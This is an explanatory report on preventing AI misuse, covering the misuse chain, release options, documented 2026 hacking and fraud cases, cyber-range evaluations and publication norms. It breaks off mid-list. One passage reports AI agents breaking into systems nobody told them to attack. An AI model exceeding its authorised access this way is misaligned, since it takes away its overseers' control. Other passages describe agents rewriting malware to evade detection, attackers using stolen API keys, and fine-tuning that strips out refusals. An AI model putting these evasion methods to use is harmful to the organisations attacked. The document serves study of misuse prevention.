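# Preventing AI misuse through responsible research norms and technical safeguards

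## What is AI misuse, and where can researchers and developers stop it?

AI misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system, or a result from AI research, to cause harm. Fraudsters use chatbots to write to their victims, hackers use coding agents to attack company networks, and some operators have used models to help build systems for tracking dissidents. Researchers and developers can work against misuse by following norms about what to research, publish and release, and by putting technical safeguards into a model or around it. Both measures also burden honest users, because much of what helps an attacker also helps people doing legitimate work.

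Accidents fall outside the definition of misuse. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence for governments, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as disruption of the labor market. A chatbot that tells a patient the wrong dose has malfunctioned. An AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks with little supervision) can also break into a computer that nobody told it to attack. Pazzanese (2026) reports in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that during 2026 agents built by four large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, broke into hundreds of systems belonging to companies and public bodies in the United States and Australia. Those were failures of control, which call for partly different remedies from misuse.

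An operation can count as AI misuse however much of the work the AI does. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described a series of hacking operations in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). AI agents carried out or coordinated most of the attacks, but people still chose the targets and went through the stolen data, so the operations count as misuse.

Intent can be very hard to infer from a request because much knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can be used for good or harm. One user asked Claude for help with a grant application for research that would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affect how easily it spreads and how well it escapes the immune system. Anthropic's systems blocked the request. The company acknowledged that such work could lead to better vaccines and treatments, but said it could also make the virus more dangerous, according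 to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026). David Stiefel, a biosecurity expert at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, argues in NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* that dual-use risk makes safeguards and monitoring essential but is no reason to stop the research.

### What a developer can release

A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. Fine-tuning can teach a model the vocabulary of tax law, but it can also make the model stop refusing dangerous requests.

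The weights of a hosted model stay on the provider's computers, and users send their requests over the internet. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. There are several forms of release between a scientific paper and a full download, and they differ most in what the developer can still do if something goes wrong.

| What the developer releases | What an outsider can do with it | What the developer can do afterwards |
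|---|---|---|
| A paper alone | Learn the method and rebuild the system, given skill, data and computing power | Hold back the code and the model, but not the idea |
| A paper with code or training data | Rebuild the system at lower cost | Take the files down, though copies may survive |
| A hosted model for selected users | Send requests | Check who the users are, watch for abuse, withdraw access |
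| A hosted model for the public | Send requests, and sometimes fine-tune through the provider's service | Block requests, close accounts, change or withdraw the model |
| Downloadable weights | Run the model in private, fine-tune it, strip out its safeguards | Publish a better version, with no means of recalling the old one |

The last row explains much of the disagreement over open models. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, an essay for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anderljung and Hazell point out that nobody can undo an open release, even if severe harm starts to emerge. How much danger a release adds depends on the marginal risk, which is the risk beyond what other available models and sources already make possible, and on the offense-defense balance, which is whether attackers or defenders gain more.

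### Who the attackers are

Attackers differ in money, patience, and exposure to the law. Opportunists often work alone and choose the easiest target. Organized criminals buy tools, divide the work, and will spend money to get past an obstacle if the returns justify it. State intelligence services have salaried staff, can pursue one target for months, and have little reason to worry about arrest.

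A chatbot's refusal may be enough to make an opportunist give up, but criminals have reason to look for other ways in. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has noticed attackers using "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the interface through which software sends requests to a hosted model, and an API key is the password for it. In one case Anthropic investigated, extortionists stole such a key from a company they had broken into and used it for about three weeks to attack others. An identity check at sign-up does little to stop someone using a real customer's key.

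States can go further because they can run their own models. They also get into commercial services. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of suspicious biological research, which mentions state actors who "routinely evade our access controls". Protecting model weights from theft by a foreign intelligence service is expensive and may be vital, but it does nothing to stop opportunists, who only need a chat interface.

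Investigators used to infer the type of attacker from the quality of the work, but Anthropic no longer trusts that inference. A politically motivated hacker with stolen API keys, several profit-seeking individuals and a state espionage operator each sustained campaigns against many victims that would have required several skilled people a year earlier. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now distinguishes high-risk from low-risk actors. Safeguards that rely on amateurs making mistakes are therefore less reliable than they were.

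### The misuse chain

Anderljung and Hazell divide misuse into three stages, called the misuse chain, and sort preventive measures by the stage at which they apply. For example, suppose a gang sets up fake dating apps (Anthropic says it disrupted a network of these) and wants a model to carry on hundreds of affectionate conversations that gradually lead to requests for money.

The gang first needs a capable model. Measures at this stage are called "capabilities interventions". The developer can train its model to decline such work and run a classifier, a smaller model that judges whether a request or an answer is dangerous. It can also keep the weights private so that the gang cannot remove the refusals by fine-tuning. Even earlier, researchers can decide not to build or publish a tool whose main use is deception.

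If the gang gets its model anyway, it sends the messages and people start to believe them. "Harm mitigation" is then mostly up to others. An app store can remove the apps, a messaging service can filter the texts, and a bank can hold a large transfer to an unfamiliar account while it calls the customer.

The last stage, harm response, begins after the victims have lost their money. It covers consequences for the gang and remedies for the victims. The police make arrests, a court orders compensation, and the bank refunds what it can. The AI provider has a smaller role, but it can close the gang's accounts and share what it has learned with the authorities and other companies.

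So researchers and developers have most of their opportunities to stop misuse at the first stage and few afterwards. The division is similar in other fields. Mitigating harm from a network intrusion is mainly the job of whoever runs the network and installs the security updates. For a biological attack, the companies that make DNA to order can help by screening orders for dangerous sequences. These later defenses partly depend on the first stage, because a lapse by a model developer can weaken a DNA supplier's screening. Bettelheim and Owens report that researchers from Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Stanford and other universities have warned that current AI models can design genetic sequences that evade screening software.

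Anderljung and Hazell argue that developers and governments should rely on the two later stages where possible, because measures at the first stage tend to be blunt and hinder legitimate use along with misuse, which they call the misuse-use tradeoff. For example, a model that will write nothing about violence frustrates crime novelists as well as propagandists. Anderljung and Hazell think restricting a capability makes most sense when the potential harm is especially large, when measures at the other stages would not be enough alone, or when the restriction can target bad uses without affecting others.

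Those tests give very different results for fraud and biological weapons. A bank can stop a payment and sometimes reverse it, but nobody can reverse an epidemic. A chatbot that refused to discuss love or money would also be of little use to anyone. The case for withholding a capability is strongest where the later stages can do least to limit harm, which is one reason developers put their tightest restrictions on certain biological questions and spend less effort on scam letters. Hacking falls between the two, though where it falls changed during 2026.

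### What misuse is on record

Bengio and colleagues report that the use of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and how severe it is remain scarce. Much of the detailed evidence comes from the companies whose models people misuse. Anthropic's September 2026 report, among the fullest of these accounts, covers December 2025 to August 2026 and seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation (copying a model's abilities into another model without permission).

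In one case, an espionage group targeted more than 20 organizations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic connects the group with Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group with ties to the Russian state. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had begun to detect its malicious software. When one did, the agents rewrote and retested the software until none did. Defenders used to gain time by publishing the fingerprint of a new attack tool, but this standard method of harm mitigation stops working if an attacker can rebuild the tool faster than defenders can fingerprint it.

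Other cases involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment to keep it private. One downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched the code for passwords and keys that programmers had left in it. Another, using AI agents for nearly all of the work, broke into a software company, took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, and then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours.

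Anthropic writes that it "disrupted" each operation, but not always before harm was done. In biology, it stopped at least one request before giving any help. In the hacking cases, the attackers had often taken the data by the time the company shut them out. The espionage group took more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African authority. Harm response succeeded in these cases after the first stage had failed.

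The biological cases are fewer and less clear. Bettelheim and Owens count five, two of which involved attempts to enhance dangerous viruses in the laboratory. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that state actors of concern have ties to significant dual-use research, but not as a sign that a biological threat was imminent.

A company's own account of misuse has limits as evidence. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and says they are not typical. It can observe only its own service, so it cannot see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers, and it cannot report misuse it failed to notice. Apart from one case of distillation, it found no misuse of its most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Their stronger safeguards may explain this, but so could misuse that escaped detection.

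The NCSC, which has nothing to sell, offers some confirmation of Anthropic's account. Martin reports that the agency has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, with incidents across several sectors. Its assessment is more measured than Anthropic's, however. It says that the attackers exploit known weaknesses and that AI has changed the speed, scale, persistence and cost of attacks without giving a typical attacker any capability that was previously out of reach. The agency's annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), likewise judges AI unlikely to change what hostile actors want and highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear, because an attack that once took a skilled team a month is still new to a person who can now attempt it alone.

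### Why the stakes rose in 2026

Safeguards matter more as AI models get better at attacking computer networks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures this ability on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. A newer range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which AISI published on December 1, 2026, reports that both OpenAI models took over the range without human help in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

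GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). That cost would deter hardly any of the attackers in Anthropic's files.

The test conditions favored the models. No security team was watching the network, an error in the setup provided a head start, and the testers had switched off the safeguards against hacking. Because those safeguards are on in public deployment, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance there.

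The absence of defenders may matter a good deal, because an unwatched network tests evasion less than any other skill. The security firm Irregular had tested GPT-6 Astra in September, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a perfect average score on individual tasks in network attack and in finding and exploiting software flaws. On evasion, the model scored 52%, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

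The top level on OpenAI's scale for such abilities is "Critical". A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". Before releasing Astra, the company said it could not rule out that the model was at "Critical".

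The AISI result is informative for preventing misuse because the safeguards were switched off, so it measures what safeguards have to hold back. In April, a failure of a provider's safeguards would have exposed small, poorly defended networks. By December, it could expose better-defended ones, as could the theft of the model's weights or the publication of an equally capable model. In response, the NCSC wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that the progress of these models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the NCSC's advice that organizations should reassess their resilience now. This advice is a call to strengthen the second stage of the chain because the first may fail.

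### How a first major attack might come about

In a pre-mortem, planners imagine that a failure has already happened and work out what led to it. Stephen Casper and colleagues at Harvard carried one out in October 2026, in the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. The paper examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments, at any point in a model's life, could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack, and it ends with nine testable predictions. Casper told Pazzanese that "major" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, thresholds that also appear in some laws on frontier AI.

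Casper expects such an attack to involve either a leading closed model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so in the first case a company has sold access to a dangerous capability before it could control how people used it. In the second, a developer has chosen to publish the weights, and distributors, such as the websites that host model files, choose whether to carry versions without safeguards. Governments can act in both cases by requiring someone to examine a model before its release. Bettelheim and Owens found in September that in the United States this examination still depended on voluntary consultation between the companies and federal officials.

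Terrorism scholars are less sure that such an attack is coming. According to an article from CTC West Point, a counterterrorism research center at the US Military Academy, many of the feared uses remain hypothetical, and terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to make propaganda, recruitment and planning easier without transforming terrorism overnight.

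The historical point is a good one, but it is less reassuring as models get cheaper. A hosted chatbot is already a cheap and adaptable tool. In *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), Antonia Juelich, who worked on the pre-mortem, reports that Boko Haram has brought AI into its combat and daily operations. That is still far from an attack on the scale Casper has in mind. A group that wanted to release a pathogen would also need materials, a laboratory and people who can work in one, none of which a model supplies. A cyberattack requires much less beyond the model, so the billion-dollar threshold looks easier to cross than the one for deaths.

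## Does publishing AI research help attackers or defenders more?

Publishing research usually helps both attackers and defenders. A paper on imitating voices gives fraudsters a method and shows banks what to prepare for. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a framework for judging which side gains more. They argue tentatively that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. AI researchers had borrowed most of their arguments about openness from computer security.

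The framework covers only deliberate harm and protection against it. It leaves out economic growth, scientific progress and outside scrutiny of laboratories, so a paper that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worth publishing.

### How the framework works

A paper helps attackers little if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. This is likely when attackers have the skill and money to make the discovery themselves, and even more likely when they share their findings with one another.

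A paper also gives attackers little help if they cannot use it. They have to find and understand it, and they may then need equipment, money and practical skills that a paper cannot supply. Defensive research can help attackers too. For example, a spammer who knows how a filter works can write messages that get past it.

Publishing a weakness helps defenders most when it is one of many hidden ones, and least when the misuse is already obvious to everyone. Defenders also need a remedy. Whether they find one depends partly on whether more people will work on the problem once they know about it, whether the weakness is superficial or part of how the system works, and whether the attack can be detected and detection would be enough to stop or deter it. The remedy must then be widely adopted, which is easier when one company can apply it for everybody than when millions of people must each change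 their locks or habits.

Shevlane and Dafoe compare software flaws with research on making pathogens, and much of the comparison carries over to AI methods for designing them.

| | A flaw in widely used software | A method for designing dangerous biological agents |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, because flaws are plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries | Less often, because few people can do the original research |
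| Can attackers use it? | Often with little skill, once someone has written the attack code | Only with materials, a laboratory and trained people |
| Does a fix exist? | Usually within weeks, and it removes the flaw completely | Sometimes not: HIV still has no vaccine |
| How fast does the fix spread? | Quickly, through automatic updates | Slowly, because a vaccine needs testing, manufacture and distribution |

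The two answers differ mainly because of the last two rows. Someone who finds a software flaw can warn the software's maker, wait for a patch and then tell the public, when the knowledge is of little use against anyone who has installed the patch. The practical difficulty of biology favors publishing because it stops most attackers. But an attacker who overcomes it may face a population with no defense, and the greater the possible harm, the more it matters whether publishing helps attackers or defenders more.

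The contrast is not absolute. Only a limited number of companies make DNA to order, so they could fix a weakness in their screening software much as a software maker would. The case for disclosing software flaws may also be weaker than it was in 2020. It assumes that users install the patch before attackers exploit the published details, and AI agents that can take over a network in hours probably leave users less time.

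Flaws in other fields are harder to patch than flaws in software. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete fix was to replace the master-key system, and locksmiths called Blaze irresponsible. The design of a uranium centrifuge helps people make a bomb but doesn't help them build a better shelter against one.

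Shevlane and Dafoe argue that much of AI is closer to these cases, because AI misuse often exploits social habits. In 2019, for example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The attack worked because people recognize one another by voice, a useful habit that no software update can change. A detector could help, but it might require monitoring calls and using a lot of computing power, and it would sometimes flag ordinary conversations. The defenders are often large technology companies whose own AI researchers may not need the published paper.

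The argument that publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders is strongest for fraud and propaganda. It applies much less well to research on finding software flaws, because defenders can use the same methods to find and patch flaws in their own systems. AI research is therefore too varied for a single publication policy.

### Who gains most from a publication

The attackers who gain most are capable enough to use a piece of knowledge but not to have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Less capable attackers cannot apply what they read, and more capable ones, such as a state agency with its own research staff, could probably have worked it out themselves.

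Publishing a discovery helps people who have the skill to apply it but could not have made it themselves. The size of this group depends on the knowledge. If only a handful of scientists in the world could have made the discovery, nearly everyone able to apply it gains from reading about it. Publishing ready-made attack code expands the group to include amateurs.

Different parts of an AI publication also help different people. A new idea most helps strong research groups that were already close to it. Code helps weaker programmers more, since strong ones can write their own from the paper. Weights most help people who cannot afford to train the model. So knowing that a foreign intelligence service could build a system anyway is not enough to decide whether to publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to consider all potential wrongdoers, not only the most capable.

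### The case for full publication

The argument over publication became heated in February 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a text generator, because of concerns about misuse. Others who built similar models defended releasing them. One such model was the University of Washington's Grover, which both writes and detects fake news articles. In *Why We Released Grover* (The Gradient, 2019), team member Rowan Zellers gave three reasons for the release.

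Zellers argued that the danger was limited. Grover could tell its own articles from human ones with 92% to 97% accuracy, and it flagged GPT-2's articles with 96% accuracy. Propagandists would also have needed a lot of human labor to keep the output on message. In the framework's terms, attackers could not yet apply the knowledge. This fairly described the models of 2019, but it soon stopped being true. Shevlane and Dafoe note that critics of OpenAI's decision had called GPT-2 too hard to steer to be useful for disinformation. Later models, including Grover, accepted a headline and other details as instructions. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore advise researchers to judge the family of methods that will follow from a paper, not just the weaknesses of one model.

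Zellers also argued that replication was easy. The largest Grover model cost only $35,000 to train, and a serious adversary could afford a bigger one. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, rebuilt GPT-2 and published their copy, which they believed showed that partial publication was futile. The case for secrecy is weaker against well-funded attackers, who could build a model themselves. But $35,000 and the skill to spend it well are real obstacles for people who could misuse a model but not build one, and published weights, including the students' copy, remove both.

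Gokaslan compared OpenAI's delay of several months with software disclosure, where the delay is often about one month. The comparison is weaker than it looks because that month gives a software maker time to write a patch, while there is no similar timetable for the public to learn to doubt what it reads.

Zellers also argued that defenders need the weights. With further training, Grover became a leading detector of machine-written news, and Zellers thought a restricted interface for researchers would either fail to prevent misuse or hinder their work. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, reasoned similarly. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, Socher first criticized OpenAI, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he acknowledged its dangers and argued that researchers needed access to guard against them.

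This argument is stronger under the framework because it rests on a real gain for defenders. The size of that gain depends on whether detection keeps working. Grover's developers found that if someone removed the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. An attacker with a copy of the detector can filter articles the same way.

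Defenders can also get a model's weights without a public release. The Grover team at first gave its largest model only to research groups that applied, and more than 30 received it. Zellers was unhappy with this because checking applicants took time and the team had set the rules on its own. He called for community norms that encourage reproducible research and discourage the early release of attacks without defenses.

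### "Someone else will publish it"

Shevlane and Dafoe say researchers deciding whether to publish a result should disregard the common argument that holding it back is pointless because another group will soon publish it. They want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If ten laboratories each publish because they expect the other nine to, their expectations come true, even if all ten would have preferred that nobody published.

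The exclusion makes sense for a field trying to form a norm, but it is less convincing when a rival has no intention of following one. If a competitor is certain to release the same method next month, withholding it gains a month at most. That delay can still help if defenders use it to prepare, but it is a much smaller benefit than prevention.

Shevlane and Dafoe also exclude a similar argument, that a paper adds only a little to what is already in print. Excluding it goes too far, because a release's marginal risk depends on what attackers can already look up, and nobody can withdraw that material. There is still reason for caution, since many small additions can eventually make up a complete method. It seems better to count what is public today and give little weight to predictions about what others will publish, since researchers who want to publish can easily make such predictions and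 then help to fulfill them.

### The unilateralist's curse

When several groups could release the same dangerous model, one of them may do so by mistake, even if all of them are careful and well-intentioned. Suppose there are ten groups, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the model safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. With twenty groups, it is about 88%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

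In general, if each of N groups has a probability p of making the mistake, the probability that at least one acts on it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

In the paper's model, an action has a true value V, which is negative if the action does more harm than good. Each group estimates V with a random error d and goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. When V is negative, this happens only if d is greater than −V, so the probability that a group goes ahead is p = 1 − F(−V), where F(x) is the probability that the error is no larger than x. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1. One group acting alone has about a 16% chance of going ahead, and with four groups the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

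Nobody in the model is selfish or biased toward action. The average of many independent estimates tends to be close to the truth, but the outcome depends on the most optimistic one. The winner's curse is a similar effect in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how one worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy prevented proper public scrutiny of nuclear policy.

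The 65% figure assumes that the groups make independent mistakes. AI laboratories read the same papers and use many of the same tests, so their errors probably overlap. If the errors coincided completely, the chance of a wrongful release would be only 10%. The model also leaves out commercial pressure, which raises the risk because a company may profit from a release that is bad for everyone else.

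The proposed remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should reduce their willingness to do so by just enough to cancel the curse. They can share their evidence and reasoning before deciding, although they may still disagree, and sharing may itself be hazardous when the research is dangerous. They can also correct their own estimates by assuming that they are the most optimistic member of the group. One of the paper's examples gives exact thresholds, though real research decisions rarely come with such precise numbers. Two groups should each act only if the estimated value exceeds 0.54, and four groups only if it exceeds 1, whereas a group alone could act on any positive estimate.

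More practically, each group could keep its own opinion but defer to a law, an institution or a majority vote. The paper's slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". If the groups cannot hold a vote, they could imagine how one would go. In the example with ten groups, six or more would wrongly favor release only about once in 6,800 cases if their errors were independent.

If only the groups able to release a technology could vote on releasing it, the vote would be biased toward release, because groups that thought it too dangerous may never have developed it. The people a release might harm would have no say.

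Giving every reviewer a veto does not solve the unilateralist's curse either, because one person's mistake can then block a safe paper instead of releasing a dangerous one. If any one of ten reviewers can block a paper, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe one, the panel will block about 65% of safe papers. Bostrom and colleagues treat the two cases as versions of the same problem.

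Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge the main objection, which is that mavericks who defied their contemporaries brought about much of what people now regard as progress. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successful rebels may be easier to remember than failed ones. They add that earlier scholars may have been too deferential, so the unilateralist's curse partly offset that deference, whereas modern science rewards independence.

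A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, takes the objection further, arguing that group loyalty, the punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding better ways of doing things already hold people back enough. One of its examples of beneficial defiance is Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands. The post accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for special caution, but says that people already understand the dangers and that well-meaning individuals play a minor part in that area.

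The objection is a good reason not to apply the principle to science in general. It has less force for the release of dangerous AI systems, because a developer that wrongly publishes a model's weights cannot get them back. Hospitals, by contrast, could have stopped requiring handwashing if Semmelweis had been wrong about it.

### Why researchers still disagree

Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, trace most of the disagreement over publication to beliefs about risks, efficacy, and future needs. Some people worry most about misuse, while others worry most that secrecy will concentrate control over AI in a few wealthy laboratories and countries. People also disagree about whether withholding research would stop or delay anyone. Finally, they differ in what they expect from future systems, and someone who expects much more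 dangerous ones soon has a reason to develop careful publication practices before they are strictly necessary.

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework helps assess misuse and efficacy, but it leaves out the concentration of power, so two people could agree on every factor in it and still disagree about publishing. Some people also value openness for its own sake, and evidence about misuse may not change their minds.

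Evidence can settle more of the remaining questions. The question of future needs was largely speculative in 2019, but models have since learned to take over defended computer networks, so the more dangerous systems have arrived. Efficacy has also become easier to measure, because researchers now test how well AI agents can rebuild published work.

### Can AI agents rebuild what researchers withhold?

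Some developers of biological AI tools publish only part of their method or data, either to protect its commercial value or to limit misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that withholding the rest may no longer protect anyone if an agent can reconstruct the tool from public information. AISI and the biosecurity organization SecureBio built ReproBAIT to test whether agents can do this.

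In a broader comparison from machine learning, *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave four AI agents 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, along with whatever the papers' authors had released. To succeed, an agent had to reproduce a chosen result from each paper within a set tolerance.

| What the papers' authors had released | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 41% |
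| Code and data, but no weights | 27% |
| No code, though the data were public | 15% |

Missing code seems to be a serious obstacle, although the three groups contained different papers, and those without code may have been harder for other reasons. Missing weights mattered less. For three of the four agents, success rates with and without weights differed by at most nine percentage points. But every experiment needed at most 96 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, so the result does not apply to models that cost millions of dollars to train.

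Cost would deter almost no one from trying. Salunkhe and colleagues spent an average of $12 per attempt and $66 per confirmed success. The failed attempts used an average of 29% of their computing allowance, which suggests that the agents lacked judgment more than resources. In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent wrote its own version of the method without checking any part against the numbers in the paper. A competent person supervising the agent could do that check.

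These rates probably understate what the best agents can do, because the test left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on 93 tasks, mostly outside machine learning, in fields such as photonics, chemistry, biology and robotics. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, fully reproduced 13 of them and earned an average of 59% of the available credit. On 71 of the 93 tasks, none of the ten systems achieved a full reproduction.

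The agents were better at setting up and running experiments than at confirming the paper's claim. GPT-6 Astra scored 73% on modeling and 53% on validation. Some runs finished without an error but gave the wrong answer. That would be a serious problem for an attacker who could not recognize a wrong answer, particularly in biology, where checking a design can require a laboratory. Another obstacle was that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 refused 12% of the tasks, which the testers then passed to another model.

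Both tests, however, set a stricter standard than an attacker may need to meet. In Salunkhe and colleagues' test, 76 of the 400 runs followed the method faithfully but missed the published number by more than the allowed tolerance. Although a scientist would count those runs as failures, a criminal might be content with a tool that works nearly as well as the original.

People working with agents have had mixed success reproducing papers. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid, 2026) describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to check papers from ICML, another machine learning conference. They fully reproduced 266 of 2,226 papers, or 12%, and verified at least one claim in about half. Missing materials and small-scale tests limited what they could establish. An expert with more time can do far better, even without AI. Salunkhe and colleagues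 cite a long-running effort by Edward Raff, who by 2019 had reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the original authors' code.

Agents are also likely to improve. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a small open-weight model, Faraday, to direct the much larger GPT-5.5. Each task was to recreate a figure removed from a paper, within an hour and with a fraction of one chip. The pair beat both GPT-5.5 alone and Claude Opus 4.8 on 60% of tasks from scientific fields outside Faraday's training. The average gains were modest, at 8% over GPT-5.5 and 6% over Claude, but they came from training only the small model.

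Withholding code therefore still gives some protection against misuse, but less than when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote. They assumed that a paper without code would mainly help skilled readers, and that weaker programmers would need the code. Agents that can write the code bring those weaker programmers into the Goldilocks zone. When a dangerous method is cheap to run, researchers now have more reason to decide whether to describe it at all, rather than rely on leaving out the code.

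## What do norms of responsible research ask, and do researchers follow them?

Scientists who follow norms of responsible research consider how someone might misuse a result before they publish it, and change what they release if the danger is serious. In AI, most of these norms are less than ten years old, and conferences have only recently begun to enforce them. Researchers follow norms about discussing risks much more often than norms about reducing them.

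An early and influential statement came from Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The 26 authors worked at universities, companies such as OpenAI, and advocacy groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and the report grew out of a workshop held in Oxford the year before. It makes four recommendations:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate and prevent misuse.
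- AI researchers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, let it influence what they study, and warn the people concerned when they can foresee a harmful application.
- The field should borrow tested practices from disciplines with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security.
- A wider range of people and experts should take part in the discussion.

The advice to researchers went against the field's habits. Most researchers posted new work openly online, and those who held something back usually wanted to stop a rival from publishing first. Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold findings for the public's sake, and suggested several arrangements to explore.

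The report considered assessing risks before publication, at least in sensitive areas such as computer security, to decide how openly to share a result. Another option was central access licensing, in which customers use a capability through a provider's service without seeing its technical details. Companies now offer hosted models in much the same way. The report also considered selective sharing, in which only organizations that meet certain conditions receive a result. For example, a method for finding software flaws could go only to trusted defenders.

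Brundage and colleagues posed these as questions and had doubts about each. Risk assessment might be premature while few critical systems used AI. Central access might stop working once computing became cheap enough for many people to build their own models. They also thought restricting code could never fully prevent misuse, because some researchers would not comply and well-funded attackers could steal what they wanted. They expected a combination of measures to be more effective against less capable attackers.

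They also warned against using fear of misuse as an excuse for secrecy really meant to stay ahead of competitors. They said anyone who restricts access should publicly explain why, so that others can judge the reasons.

### Precedents from biology

Biologists had faced similar decisions. In 1974 a group of them called for a pause in certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for more dangerous experiments. They set these rules while the technique was still new.

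The dispute over H5N1 bird flu research began after two teams had finished altering the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In December 2011 an American advisory board recommended publishing their papers without the full methods. The board accepted revised versions in March 2012, and both papers appeared within a few months. Reviewers who come in this late can only choose between publishing a result and censoring it, which is one reason that later advice for AI researchers is to hold the first review near the start of a project.

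### What an author can choose

Researchers first decide whether to start a project, or whether to do it in a less dangerous form. Once the work is done, they can decide separately whether to release the conclusions, method, code, data and model weights. For example, a paper can show that an attack is possible without including the code to carry it out.

Norms also cover when researchers share their work and with whom. In coordinated disclosure, researchers tell those who can fix a weakness before they tell the public. In a staged release, they release a model or result in steps and watch for harm between steps. They can also limit access, for example by giving sensitive material only to people whose identity and purpose someone has checked.

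The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) suggests how to build such choices into ordinary scientific work. The Partnership is a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups. It made six recommendations, two for each of three audiences:

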